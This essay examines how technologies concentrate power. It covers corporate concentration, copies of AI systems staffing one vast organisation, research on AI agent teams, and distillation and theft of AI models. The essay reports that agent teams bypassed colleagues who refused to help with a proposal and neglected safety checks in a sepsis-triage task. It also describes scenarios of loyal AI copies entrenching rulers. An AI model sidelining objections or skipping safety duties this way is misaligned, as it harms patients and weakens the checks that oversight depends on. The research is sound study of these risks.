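The internet scores higher than the other three on copying and on modularity. Its core is a set of protocols, published rules for how computers exchange packets of data. American researchers designed them in the 1970s with military funding, and no one needs permission or has to pay a fee to write software that follows them. In 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the World Wide Web, gave up its rights to the web's basic software. The network carries packets regardless of their contents, so an inventor can add a new service without permission from the companies that own the cables. In the 1990s almost anyone with a computer and a telephone line could set up a website.

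Many people expected these traits to spread power, and at first they did. Then a few companies built services on the open network and grew very large. In August 2024 an American federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, where it handled about 90 per cent of queries. That share alone gives a Herfindahl index of at least 90² = 8,100.

The internet's protocols specify how data moves but not who keeps the records of people's friends, searches and purchases. A social network becomes more useful to each member as others join, so new members tend to choose the largest one, and a rival with better software may still fail. Email's protocol, by contrast, lets customers of different providers write to each other, so nobody has to join the largest provider to reach its users. Platforms also have high fixed costs, since serving a billion people takes huge data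 centres. They keep their ranking systems secret, although anyone can read the protocols they run on. The open protocols may even have helped the largest platforms, which could reach customers everywhere without building their own networks. Similarly, the open design of the IBM personal computer enriched the suppliers of its processor and operating system more than IBM.

Governments have used the same internet protocols in different ways. Protesters in Egypt organised partly through social media in January 2011. The government cut off nearly all internet access for about five days, but President Mubarak still resigned the following week. China's government has filtered foreign sites since around the turn of the century and requires companies to censor what users post. It also blocked many American services, which left room for domestic giants such as Tencent, so its policy affected the balance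 of power among states and firms as well as its power over citizens. In the United States, documents leaked in 2013 revealed that intelligence agencies were obtaining users' data from the largest internet companies. A government can get most people's messages from a few firms if those firms hold them.

### A century of larger firms

Electricity and computing spread during a long rise in the share of corporate assets held by big companies. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) tracks this rise using old tax statistics that sort American corporations by size. The largest 1 per cent of corporations held 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent by 2018. The share of the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. Many tiny new companies could raise these shares simply by increasing the number of firms that make up the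 top 1 per cent. Kwon and colleagues therefore also compared the top 1 per cent with the top 10 per cent, and found much the same trend.

The timing gives some reason to link the trend to technology. Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and faster in services, retail and wholesale afterwards, which roughly matches when mass production and then computers transformed those industries. In an earlier draft with the same title, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) reported that concentration rose most when and where firms invested heavily in research and information technology. The published version is more cautious and lists technology as one of several possible causes, along with competition policy, demography and low interest rates.

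Business has also become more concentrated outside America. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) found that sales, profits and equity capital became more concentrated over the past century in most of the ten advanced economies it studied. According to a summary in NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses*, the top 1 per cent of firms now make about 80 per cent of sales in many countries, up from about 50 per cent in the early twentieth century, while their share of jobs has stayed fairly stable. Large firms have evidently increased their sales without hiring in proportion, so a company's market share can grow much faster than its workforce.

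None of this shows that big firms gained power over their customers. If a national chain opens a shop in a town with one grocer and takes half the trade, the chain's share of national sales rises, while the town's Herfindahl index falls from 10,000 to 5,000. Kwon and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about market power, and they found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales. Their results make it harder to attribute the rise in concentration to any one technology, because concentration kept rising after Congress broke up the electricity pyramids and also rose in countries that owned and regulated their industries differently.

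### Why the inventor doesn't always win

In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021) argues that a state gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout its economy than by dominating innovation in new, fast-growing industries. Spreading the technology takes decades and depends on institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers, so a country with fewer brilliant inventors can still gain more than its rivals. The standard "leading-sector" account, which the historian Paul Kennedy helped popularise (IMF, 2024), holds instead that a country rises by dominating innovation in those industries and collecting monopoly profits from them.

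If leading sectors drive a country's rise, the country should gain soon after the breakthrough, mainly through profits from innovation in a few industries. If diffusion drives it, the gains should come late, through wide adoption, and be spread across many industries. Ding checked these predictions in three periods.

The first case is Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution. Ding gives more weight to iron machinery, which spread gradually through many trades, and to the mechanics who could build and maintain it, than to cotton, the rapidly growing industry a leading-sector theorist would emphasise. In his account, British industrialisation surged late, which fits the slow start of steam, since water still drove more British machinery than steam did in 1800.

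Ding's second case is the period before the First World War, when both the United States and Germany were catching up with Britain. Germany excelled in new science-based industries such as chemicals. Ding attributes America's greater success to interchangeable manufacture, which means making parts uniform enough to fit any copy of a product, and to colleges that trained many mechanical engineers of average ability.

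Japan is the most informative case because the theories predict different outcomes for it. From 1960 to 1990, Japan outgrew the United States in the leading sectors and came to dominate the production of important electronics. The leading-sector account predicts that Japan would then overtake the United States. Instead, Japan stopped catching up in income per head in the 1990s and fell further behind in computer use. Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005 the United States had almost twice as many computers per person as Japan. Ding links this gap to America's larger supply of people trained in computing.

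Japan also suffered a property crash, a banking crisis and an ageing population in those years, any of which could have slowed it down. The leading-sector account is also hard to test fairly, because scholars disagree about which sectors were leading, and in the British case iron and steam power are candidates under both theories. The three cases Ding selected aren't enough to decide between the theories, but other evidence also supports his. Horowitz notes that Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but expected it mainly to scout for battleships, and the American and Japanese navies gained more by treating it as a floating airfield.

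Ding's theory implies that a technology can spread to everyone and still make the strongest states stronger. If a design is easy to copy, its inventor can't keep a monopoly for long, as Britain found when Slater and Cockerill took its textile machine designs abroad. But the benefits go to whoever has the skills, customers and equipment to use the copies, such as a port full of merchants in 1500 or a country full of mechanics in 1850.

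### What four cases can't separate

Suppose someone wanted to estimate the effect of each trait on how concentrated power became. The simplest model is

outcome = a + b₁ × copyability + b₂ × fixed cost + b₃ × modularity + b₄ × legibility.

Four technologies give only four equations for five unknowns, so infinitely many sets of effects fit equally well. The effect of legibility is especially hard to estimate because legibility hardly varies. Engineers could understand most of the workings of all four technologies, the main exceptions being early type metal and the secret parts of internet platforms. The historical record therefore provides very little evidence about machines as opaque as today's AI models.

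Finding a single trait that matches the outcomes wouldn't help much, because a match could easily happen by luck. For example, three traits could each divide the four technologies into two highs and two lows in a different way, while coin tosses decided whether each technology concentrated or spread power among states, among firms, and between rulers and citizens. Each of these three levels would have 16 possible patterns of outcomes, and 6 of them would match one of the traits perfectly, either directly or in reverse. The chance of a perfect match on at least one level would be 1 − (10/16)³, or about 76 per cent, even though no trait had any effect.

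The distribution of power may also affect how quickly technologies spread. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied the adoption of twenty important technologies in nearly 160 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power among states was less concentrated. They argue that established industries lobby against newcomers, and that leaders override this lobbying only when they fear falling behind foreign rivals. Some technologies may therefore have spread quickly because power was already dispersed, in which case someone comparing traits with outcomes would wrongly credit the technologies' design.

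A few patterns are better supported than the rest. General-purpose technologies usually concentrated power at some levels and spread it at others, as steam, electricity and the internet all did. Where part of a system was too costly to duplicate, or grew more valuable with each user, its owner usually gained power over the people who depended on it. The evidence for this comes mainly from electric wires and internet platforms, but the mechanism is clear in each case. When skilled people could leave with the knowledge, secrecy and export bans delayed rivals but didn't stop them. The atomic bomb is a reason not to extend this last pattern to every technology, because it also required scarce materials and governments opposed its spread much more strongly.

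The influence of law is the best supported of these patterns, because in several cases the law changed while the technology stayed nearly the same. Examples include English printing before and after 1695 and American electricity before and after 1935. A forecaster who knew only electricity's design traits might have predicted that each town would have one supplier, but not who would own it.

Rated coarsely, the four technologies compare as follows.

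| | Printing | Steam | Electricity | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ease of copying** | Low at first, higher once the secret of casting type was out | Moderate; needed skilled mechanics | Moderate for equipment; needed an electrical industry | Very high for protocols; low for a platform's user base |
| **Fixed cost** | Moderate; four to ten years of a craftsman's wages | Moderate for a mill, high for a railway | Very high for power stations and wires | Low to join, very high to serve a billion users |
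| **Modularity** | High for type; the shop needed every input | Moderate | High for appliances, low for the grid | Very high |
| **Legibility** | High, except for the type metal | High | High | High for protocols, low for platforms |
| **Among states** | Spread widely; port cities gained most | Spread to a few industrial states, which gained power over the rest | Favoured states with a strong civilian industry | American giants, with Chinese rivals behind a filter |
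| **Among firms** | Thousands of small firms | Many mills; cottage producers lost out | Local monopolies; national pyramids in the US until the break-up after 1935 | Open entry at first, then a few dominant platforms |
| **Rulers and citizens** | Rulers lost control, then regained much of it by licensing | Mixed | Depended on who owned the grid | Both protest and surveillance became easier |

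## Does cheap copying let one organisation grow without limit?

Even the largest companies employ only a small share of the world's workers. One reason is that employees have their own interests, so a company must spend time and money supervising them, rewarding them and settling their disputes. An organisation staffed by copies of one AI system might avoid most of this and keep growing as long as it had the computing power to run more copies.

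### Why companies stop growing

The computer engineer Wei Dai set out this argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. Dai starts by noting that a large company can spread its fixed costs over more sales, and that some products become more useful as more people use them. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging, because they stop overcharging each other.

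For example, suppose one monopoly makes engines at no cost and another builds boats, with engines as its only cost. Customers buy 100 boats minus one for each dollar of the price. The engine maker earns the most by charging $50 per engine, the boat builder then charges $75 per boat, and customers buy 25 boats. If the two companies merge, the boat division gets its engines at cost, the most profitable boat price falls to $50, and customers buy 50 boats. Total profit rises from $1,875 to $2,500, even though customers pay less per boat.

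According to Dai, the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and a company stops growing when this cost cancels out the advantages of size. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to deal with each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Dai attributes most of the cost to differences in what people want. Employees may serve themselves at the company's expense, which economists call the principal–agent problem. They may also hide what they know, so managers have to check up on them.

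If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wants, no worker would have a reason to mislead another, so almost all of these costs would disappear while the advantages of size remained. Dai saw no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. Some governments might realise this, nationalise everything and hand it to an AGI loyal to a supreme leader or a small group. They could then outcompete countries that refused. This last step relies on the kind of competition between societies that Dafoe described, so it would lose its force if the countries that refused could safely fall behind.

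A simple model shows how much coordination costs could matter. Suppose a company with n workers has a net output per worker of

n^0.1 − c·n^0.5.

The first term is the advantage of size, and the second is the output lost to coordination, which grows faster. Output per worker is highest where the two terms grow at the same rate, which is when 0.1·n^−0.9 = 0.5·c·n^−0.5. Solving for n gives a best size of (0.2/c)^2.5. If c is 0.01, the best size is about 1,800 workers. If copying cuts c to 0.001, the best size rises to about 570,000, and output per worker is 78 per cent higher than in the smaller company.

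The best size is still finite, but a further tenfold cut in c would raise it to about 180 million workers, roughly the whole American labour force. The result also depends heavily on the exponents, which are invented. If coordination costs grew with n^0.2 instead of n^0.5, the best size would be about 10^17 workers even with c at 0.01, which is effectively no limit. Dai's conclusion therefore depends on how quickly the remaining costs grow with size, as well as on how many copying removes.

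### Loyal copies

An earlier version of the argument concerned brain emulations, hypothetical software copies of particular human brains that could do the same work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

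Superorganisms would get much of their advantage from saved states. The operator could save an emulation when it was rested and most productive, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Operators could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the best. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would resist this, but a member of a superorganism would accept it.

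The same technique could produce loyal staff. An operator could put one emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged temptations, inspect its software, and then copy it as often as necessary. Experience might gradually change a copy's values, so the operator would replace it with a fresh one before they could drift far. (The weakness is that if the tests missed a hidden disloyalty, every copy would share it.)

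Shulman saw this as a route to a singleton. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies that shared the same values, and assign a copy to watch each resident. Rival superorganisms might also combine into one by inspecting each other. Shulman noted that such a government could use its staff to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. In either case, the copies would remove a check on today's rulers, who depend on many people who might refuse an order.

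*What fully automated firms will look like*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, applies similar ideas to AI descended from today's language models. Google has about 30,000 middle managers, and Patel imagines replacing them all with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, and a central model would absorb what they learned. A company could also copy an entire team that worked well together. Human companies can't copy their teams this way, which may be why the best-run ones haven't replicated themselves in every industry.

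Patel also draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because some work is cheaper to organise internally than to buy on the market. If copies make internal work much cheaper, companies should grow. But Patel doesn't think a single "gigafirm" is inevitable, because a company's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses now provide. Without that test, a very large company could become efficient at making things nobody wants. Copying may also move the principal–agent problem instead of ending it, since the copies in charge would know everything about the company while its shareholders knew as little as before. Patel is only 25 per cent confident that this picture roughly describes how such firms will work.

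### Would shared values be enough?

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman that both evolution and human organisations achieve a lot of loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a species do, and a team shares them more than a nation does. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination. For example, two rescue parties that both want to find a lost hiker may still search the same valley.

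Hanson also doubted that values would stay the same across a large organisation. Shulman seemed to treat them as a small file that every part of a system could share, but a mind's values may be hard to separate from the rest of it. Copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values as well as different skills, and detecting and correcting these changes could take a lot of resources. Merging several specialised copies into one mind with all their skills may also be hard. An organisation could avoid the problem by using only short-lived copies of a single emulation, but it would then innovate less, and the emulation that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Selecting for extreme loyalty could also weaken other traits, perhaps mental agility, since evolution has already fitted human minds to loyal teams.

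Finally, Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before it was created to the terms of its life, including that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. A society of emulations would need property law anyway, to prevent theft and enslavement, and extending that law to dealings between copies would take little extra work. Hanson accepted that workers doing similar jobs would often be copies of one highly trained emulation and so would coordinate a little better. He expected somewhat larger organisations, but not one that covered the world.

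The objection about merging is weaker for current AI systems than for emulated brains. Agents built on language models mostly record what they learn on a job as text, which any other copy can read, without changing the underlying model. The objection is stronger if developers retrain copies separately. *AGIs as collectives* points out that members of such a group could have different goals, and that developers might struggle to retrain the group because they couldn't tell which member deserved credit for a joint result. Hanson's point about contracts is a less convincing reply to Dai, because no contract can specify everything an employee should do, and companies supervise their staff partly for that reason.

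The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling if developers can build human-level AGI and make it loyal. But loyalty doesn't remove the difficulty of moving information between parts of an organisation that have different information. The argument also works less well if the economy runs on many specialised AI services instead of copies of one general system. Shah expected competition law to keep companies from gaining too much power, so he worried mainly about governments that their citizens no longer controlled.

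Dai replied that loyal copies could ask each other for any information they needed. If a company became too complicated to plan centrally, it could run its divisions almost as separate businesses and have the centre look for rare chances to cooperate. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. The two still disagreed about politics, because Dai thought that competition between countries would eventually weaken the laws that restrain large companies. Dai acknowledged that many people in the West had once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, which is a reason to distrust forecasts like this one.

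### Turning local knowledge into data

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known explanation of why central planning fails. In a 1945 essay, he argued that much economic knowledge is about particular times and places, such as knowing that a lorry is half-empty or what a customer's habits are. The people who have this knowledge often can't put it into words, and no planner could process all of it, so those people should make the decisions themselves. Planners would face this problem even if everyone were perfectly loyal.

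Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both parts of Hayek's case. It can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and it lets headquarters process far more data. They model a headquarters and several local managers, such as those running a chain's cafés. In the model, when only the managers can have the local knowledge, it is better for them to own the cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she left the chain.

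Once the knowledge can move, the balance depends on what coordination is worth. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of K of them. Let λ be the factor by which central direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the fraction of that value (before the multiplication) that the manager could achieve alone. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

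λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés, α = 0.2 and a headquarters that can track only 25 of the cafés, central ownership is better if λ exceeds about 4.8. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, λ only has to exceed 1.2. Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The early evidence comes mostly from retailing and older information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies shops got instructions from a central computer system on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store stocked. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017.

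At the two companies, headquarters took over decisions that local managers used to make, as the model predicts. The market shares are weaker evidence, because cheap imports and larger shops could also have favoured big chains. In a less encouraging trial, the AI developer Anthropic let its AI model Claude make every key decision for a small shop, which failed to make a profit.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several exceptions. People still have an advantage in some physical work, in reading faces and voices, and in rare situations for which there is little data. Distance matters even if AI makes every decision, since a rover on Mars can't wait several minutes for instructions from Earth. Laws may require a human pilot or judge, and people may prefer one anyway. AI can also spread knowledge outwards, so a café owner who can get a large chain's expertise from a model has less need to join the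 chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect more centralisation where local decisions strongly affect one another.

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can now test parts of these arguments on teams of AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. The agents in a team often run on the same model, so they start with the same training and values.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and total computation. Teams did up to 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which they could divide into parts, but up to 70 per cent worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones. A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one place, whereas team members must compress what they have learned into messages.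 Shah said loyalty wouldn't remove this problem. Newer models may handle it better, but *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which the benefits of adding agents levelled off or reversed.

Teams may also behave differently from the agents in them. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave business tasks that raised ethical problems to single agents and to teams. In their main results, which used Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals but followed the developer's rules of conduct less closely. When some agents in a simulated consultancy refused to help with a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. A harmful order might therefore meet less resistance from such a team than from a single copy of the same model.

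Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible. Programs built by a team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but 5 points or less for the two weakest.

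The main reason was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. Differences in these behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Having agents chat as a group or review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them.

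In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less than it had in the first task. The study covered only Claude models and measured how teams traded safety against cost, not how productive they were. It still supports Hanson's claim that identical values don't guarantee coordination. But the remedy was a document and a change of job description, so an organisation might be able to solve this particular problem with little effort.

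The agents in those teams worked towards a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each served a different person with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their work. With the model Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, and a team whose members could message each other achieved 30 per cent. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 82 to 25 per cent for one OpenAI model and from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

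The single agent did better in all four of the study's settings, as Dai would predict, since it had no colleagues with other loyalties. But many of the failures had little to do with conflicting interests. When agents placed group orders or bookings, the agent completing the purchase nearly always received one user's special request, but often only after it had committed to the purchase. Rerunning failed cases with Opus 5 agents fixed 46 per cent of them with no changes, and 73 per cent when the agents had to read their messages first.

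At a simulated clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate at booking urgent patients from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent. The single agent apparently worked without those instructions, so the comparison favours the team. Even so, the instructions helped the team a great deal while each agent kept its own client. We also can't tell from the study how large a company of copies could grow, because one agent that serves everyone has limited capacity, and a larger organisation would have to become a team.

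Some large teams of AI agents have already done impressive work for one person. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000 in computing charges, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. One researcher gave occasional instructions about priorities, and the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal.

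The first attempts at the proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to prove next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, agents also usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it, which caught several errors early.

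These projects suggest that one person can already direct a workforce that would once have needed many salaries and several layers of management. But they had an advantage most businesses lack, because the proof checker Lean could reject a faulty proof immediately. A company designing a new car might wait years to learn from customers that its agents had made a mistake.

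## Does cheap copying put the same capability in rivals' hands?

A developer that staffs a company with copies of its best model gains much less advantage if its rivals can do the same. But rivals seldom get the model's file. They more often get something less complete, such as millions of the model's answers or a former employee's memory of how the developer trained it.

### Four routes out

Rivals gain the most when a developer publishes a model's weights, although they still need the hardware to run it. The download usually leaves out the training data and the search tools, filters and other software that surround the model in the developer's own product. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind an AI benchmark called WeirdML, also warns that bugs at companies that host open models for others can make a model perform subtly worse than it should.

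A rival can get the same model file by stealing it. The main difficulty is breaking in and copying the file out, which a developer can make harder by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At a million bits per second, a thief would need 8 million seconds, or about three months, to copy it. People who already have access don't need to break in. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. A thief gets no updates and can't openly sell the model without revealing the theft.

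Distillation copies some of a model's behaviour without access to its weights. A rival sends the model questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The rival pays for the answers and the extra training, and it needs a fairly capable model to start with. The copy is partial because the rival's model can learn only what the answers reveal. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* points out that the original developer's safety restrictions may not carry over.

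Ideas are the easiest thing to copy but the most expensive to use, because the recipient still has to pay for a full training run and work out whatever is missing. Papers and employees can carry a training method to another company, as Samuel Slater carried the design of a spinning machine to America. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Sometimes just knowing that a method works helps. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1-preview, a model from September 2024 that reasoned at length before answering. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1-preview on several tests, and published its weights and a description of its method.

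### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. In distillation, a developer takes text that a stronger "teacher" model has written and trains a "student" model to make the same choices. For each token x in the teacher's text, training reduces

loss = −ln s(x),

where s(x) is the probability that the student gave to x. If the student gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the loss is about 0.2, and the student will usually write what the teacher wrote.

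A company that distils its own model can also use all of the teacher's token probabilities, t(x), and train the student to reduce −Σ t(x) ln s(x), where s(x) is the student's probability for token x and the sum covers all possible tokens. For example, a teacher completing the phrase "take this tablet with" might give "food" a probability of 70 per cent, "water" 25 per cent and "milk" 5 per cent. The owner gets all three numbers from one query, while an outsider who sees only the finished text gets one word and would have to repeat the query many times to estimate the probabilities.

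Outsiders can partly make up for this by collecting more useful text. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model can learn more from that reasoning than from the answer alone. A rival can also have the teacher grade the student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores. Distillation is also a legitimate technique that leading developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

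A leading system's answers cost little compared with the research behind them. At $25 per million tokens, 28.8 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost a rival about $1.4 million, while developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions. Longer answers would cost more, but the rival may not pay full price. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) reports that resellers in China's grey market charge as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. The rival's larger expense is its own base model, which distillation improves but doesn't replace.

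### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

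In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of a larger campaign. The letter cited more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a news report on Euronext. In September, Anthropic gave much higher totals in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and accused more companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models.

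| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |

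The periods differ, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of the companies. Some of the growth may reflect better detection. Alibaba's September total overlaps with the campaign in the June letter, so the two figures can't be added together.

The September report also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own models' work. If this is true, some customers who thought they were seeing a rival's capability were seeing Anthropic's. Testers can avoid this problem by downloading a model's weights and running them on computers they choose.

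None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Alibaba hadn't replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when it reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's exchanges with Claude for distillation.

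The US and Chinese governments also disagree about distillation. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported. In a joint advisory in September, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless the next day. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use themselves, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

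Similar accusations from several American organisations make it more likely that large-scale distillation took place. But American developers would benefit if their government restrained Chinese rivals, and outsiders can't inspect the account records that link the traffic to particular companies. The claim that a named company trained a particular model on Claude's answers is therefore still unproven.

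### How much distillation explains

Mahmood told a US House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that Chinese companies use distillation to create near-frontier models without costly innovation. According to CyberScoop, the three agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. But the number of exchanges measures only the effort put into a campaign, and even Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a given campaign improved a model. Anthropic says it got significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This makes a large benefit plausible, but it doesn't show how much any accused company gained.

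The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation to train its model. If training costs kept falling fourfold a year, as they have for GPT-4-level models, ordinary progress over those six months would explain a factor of about two. Distillation, clever engineering and errors in the estimates would have to explain the remaining factor of five or six. Those errors could be large, because Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

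Experts also disagree about Kimi K3. In July 2026, US officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled it from an American model. Researchers then pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a better test because Anthropic has kept its Mythos models from the general public and has seen no attempts to distil them. Yet Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). If both statements are right, Z.ai came close to the hacking ability of a model it probably couldn't query. It may still have learned from other models. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai distilled the hacking skills of another American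 company's top model, using challenges that its researchers had built from public lists of software flaws. A computer can check whether an attempt at such a challenge succeeds, so a model can keep improving through practice after it has learned what it can from another model.

Distillation therefore probably helped several followers, perhaps a lot, but we can't tell from public evidence how much of their progress came from it rather than from their own research and ideas in published papers.

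### How far behind open models are

All four routes affect the lag, which is the time a follower takes to match the leader. Epoch measures this for open-weight models, which anyone can test. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the open model with the highest ECI, then the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. The lag was the time between the two dates. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the ECI. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

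The average lag was four months, and the average difference was 8 points. The 5 per cent rule makes the lag shorter. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's own score to be higher than the closed model's. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, which beat GPT-5 but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. By the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it came out, and its lag kept growing until a better open model replaced it.

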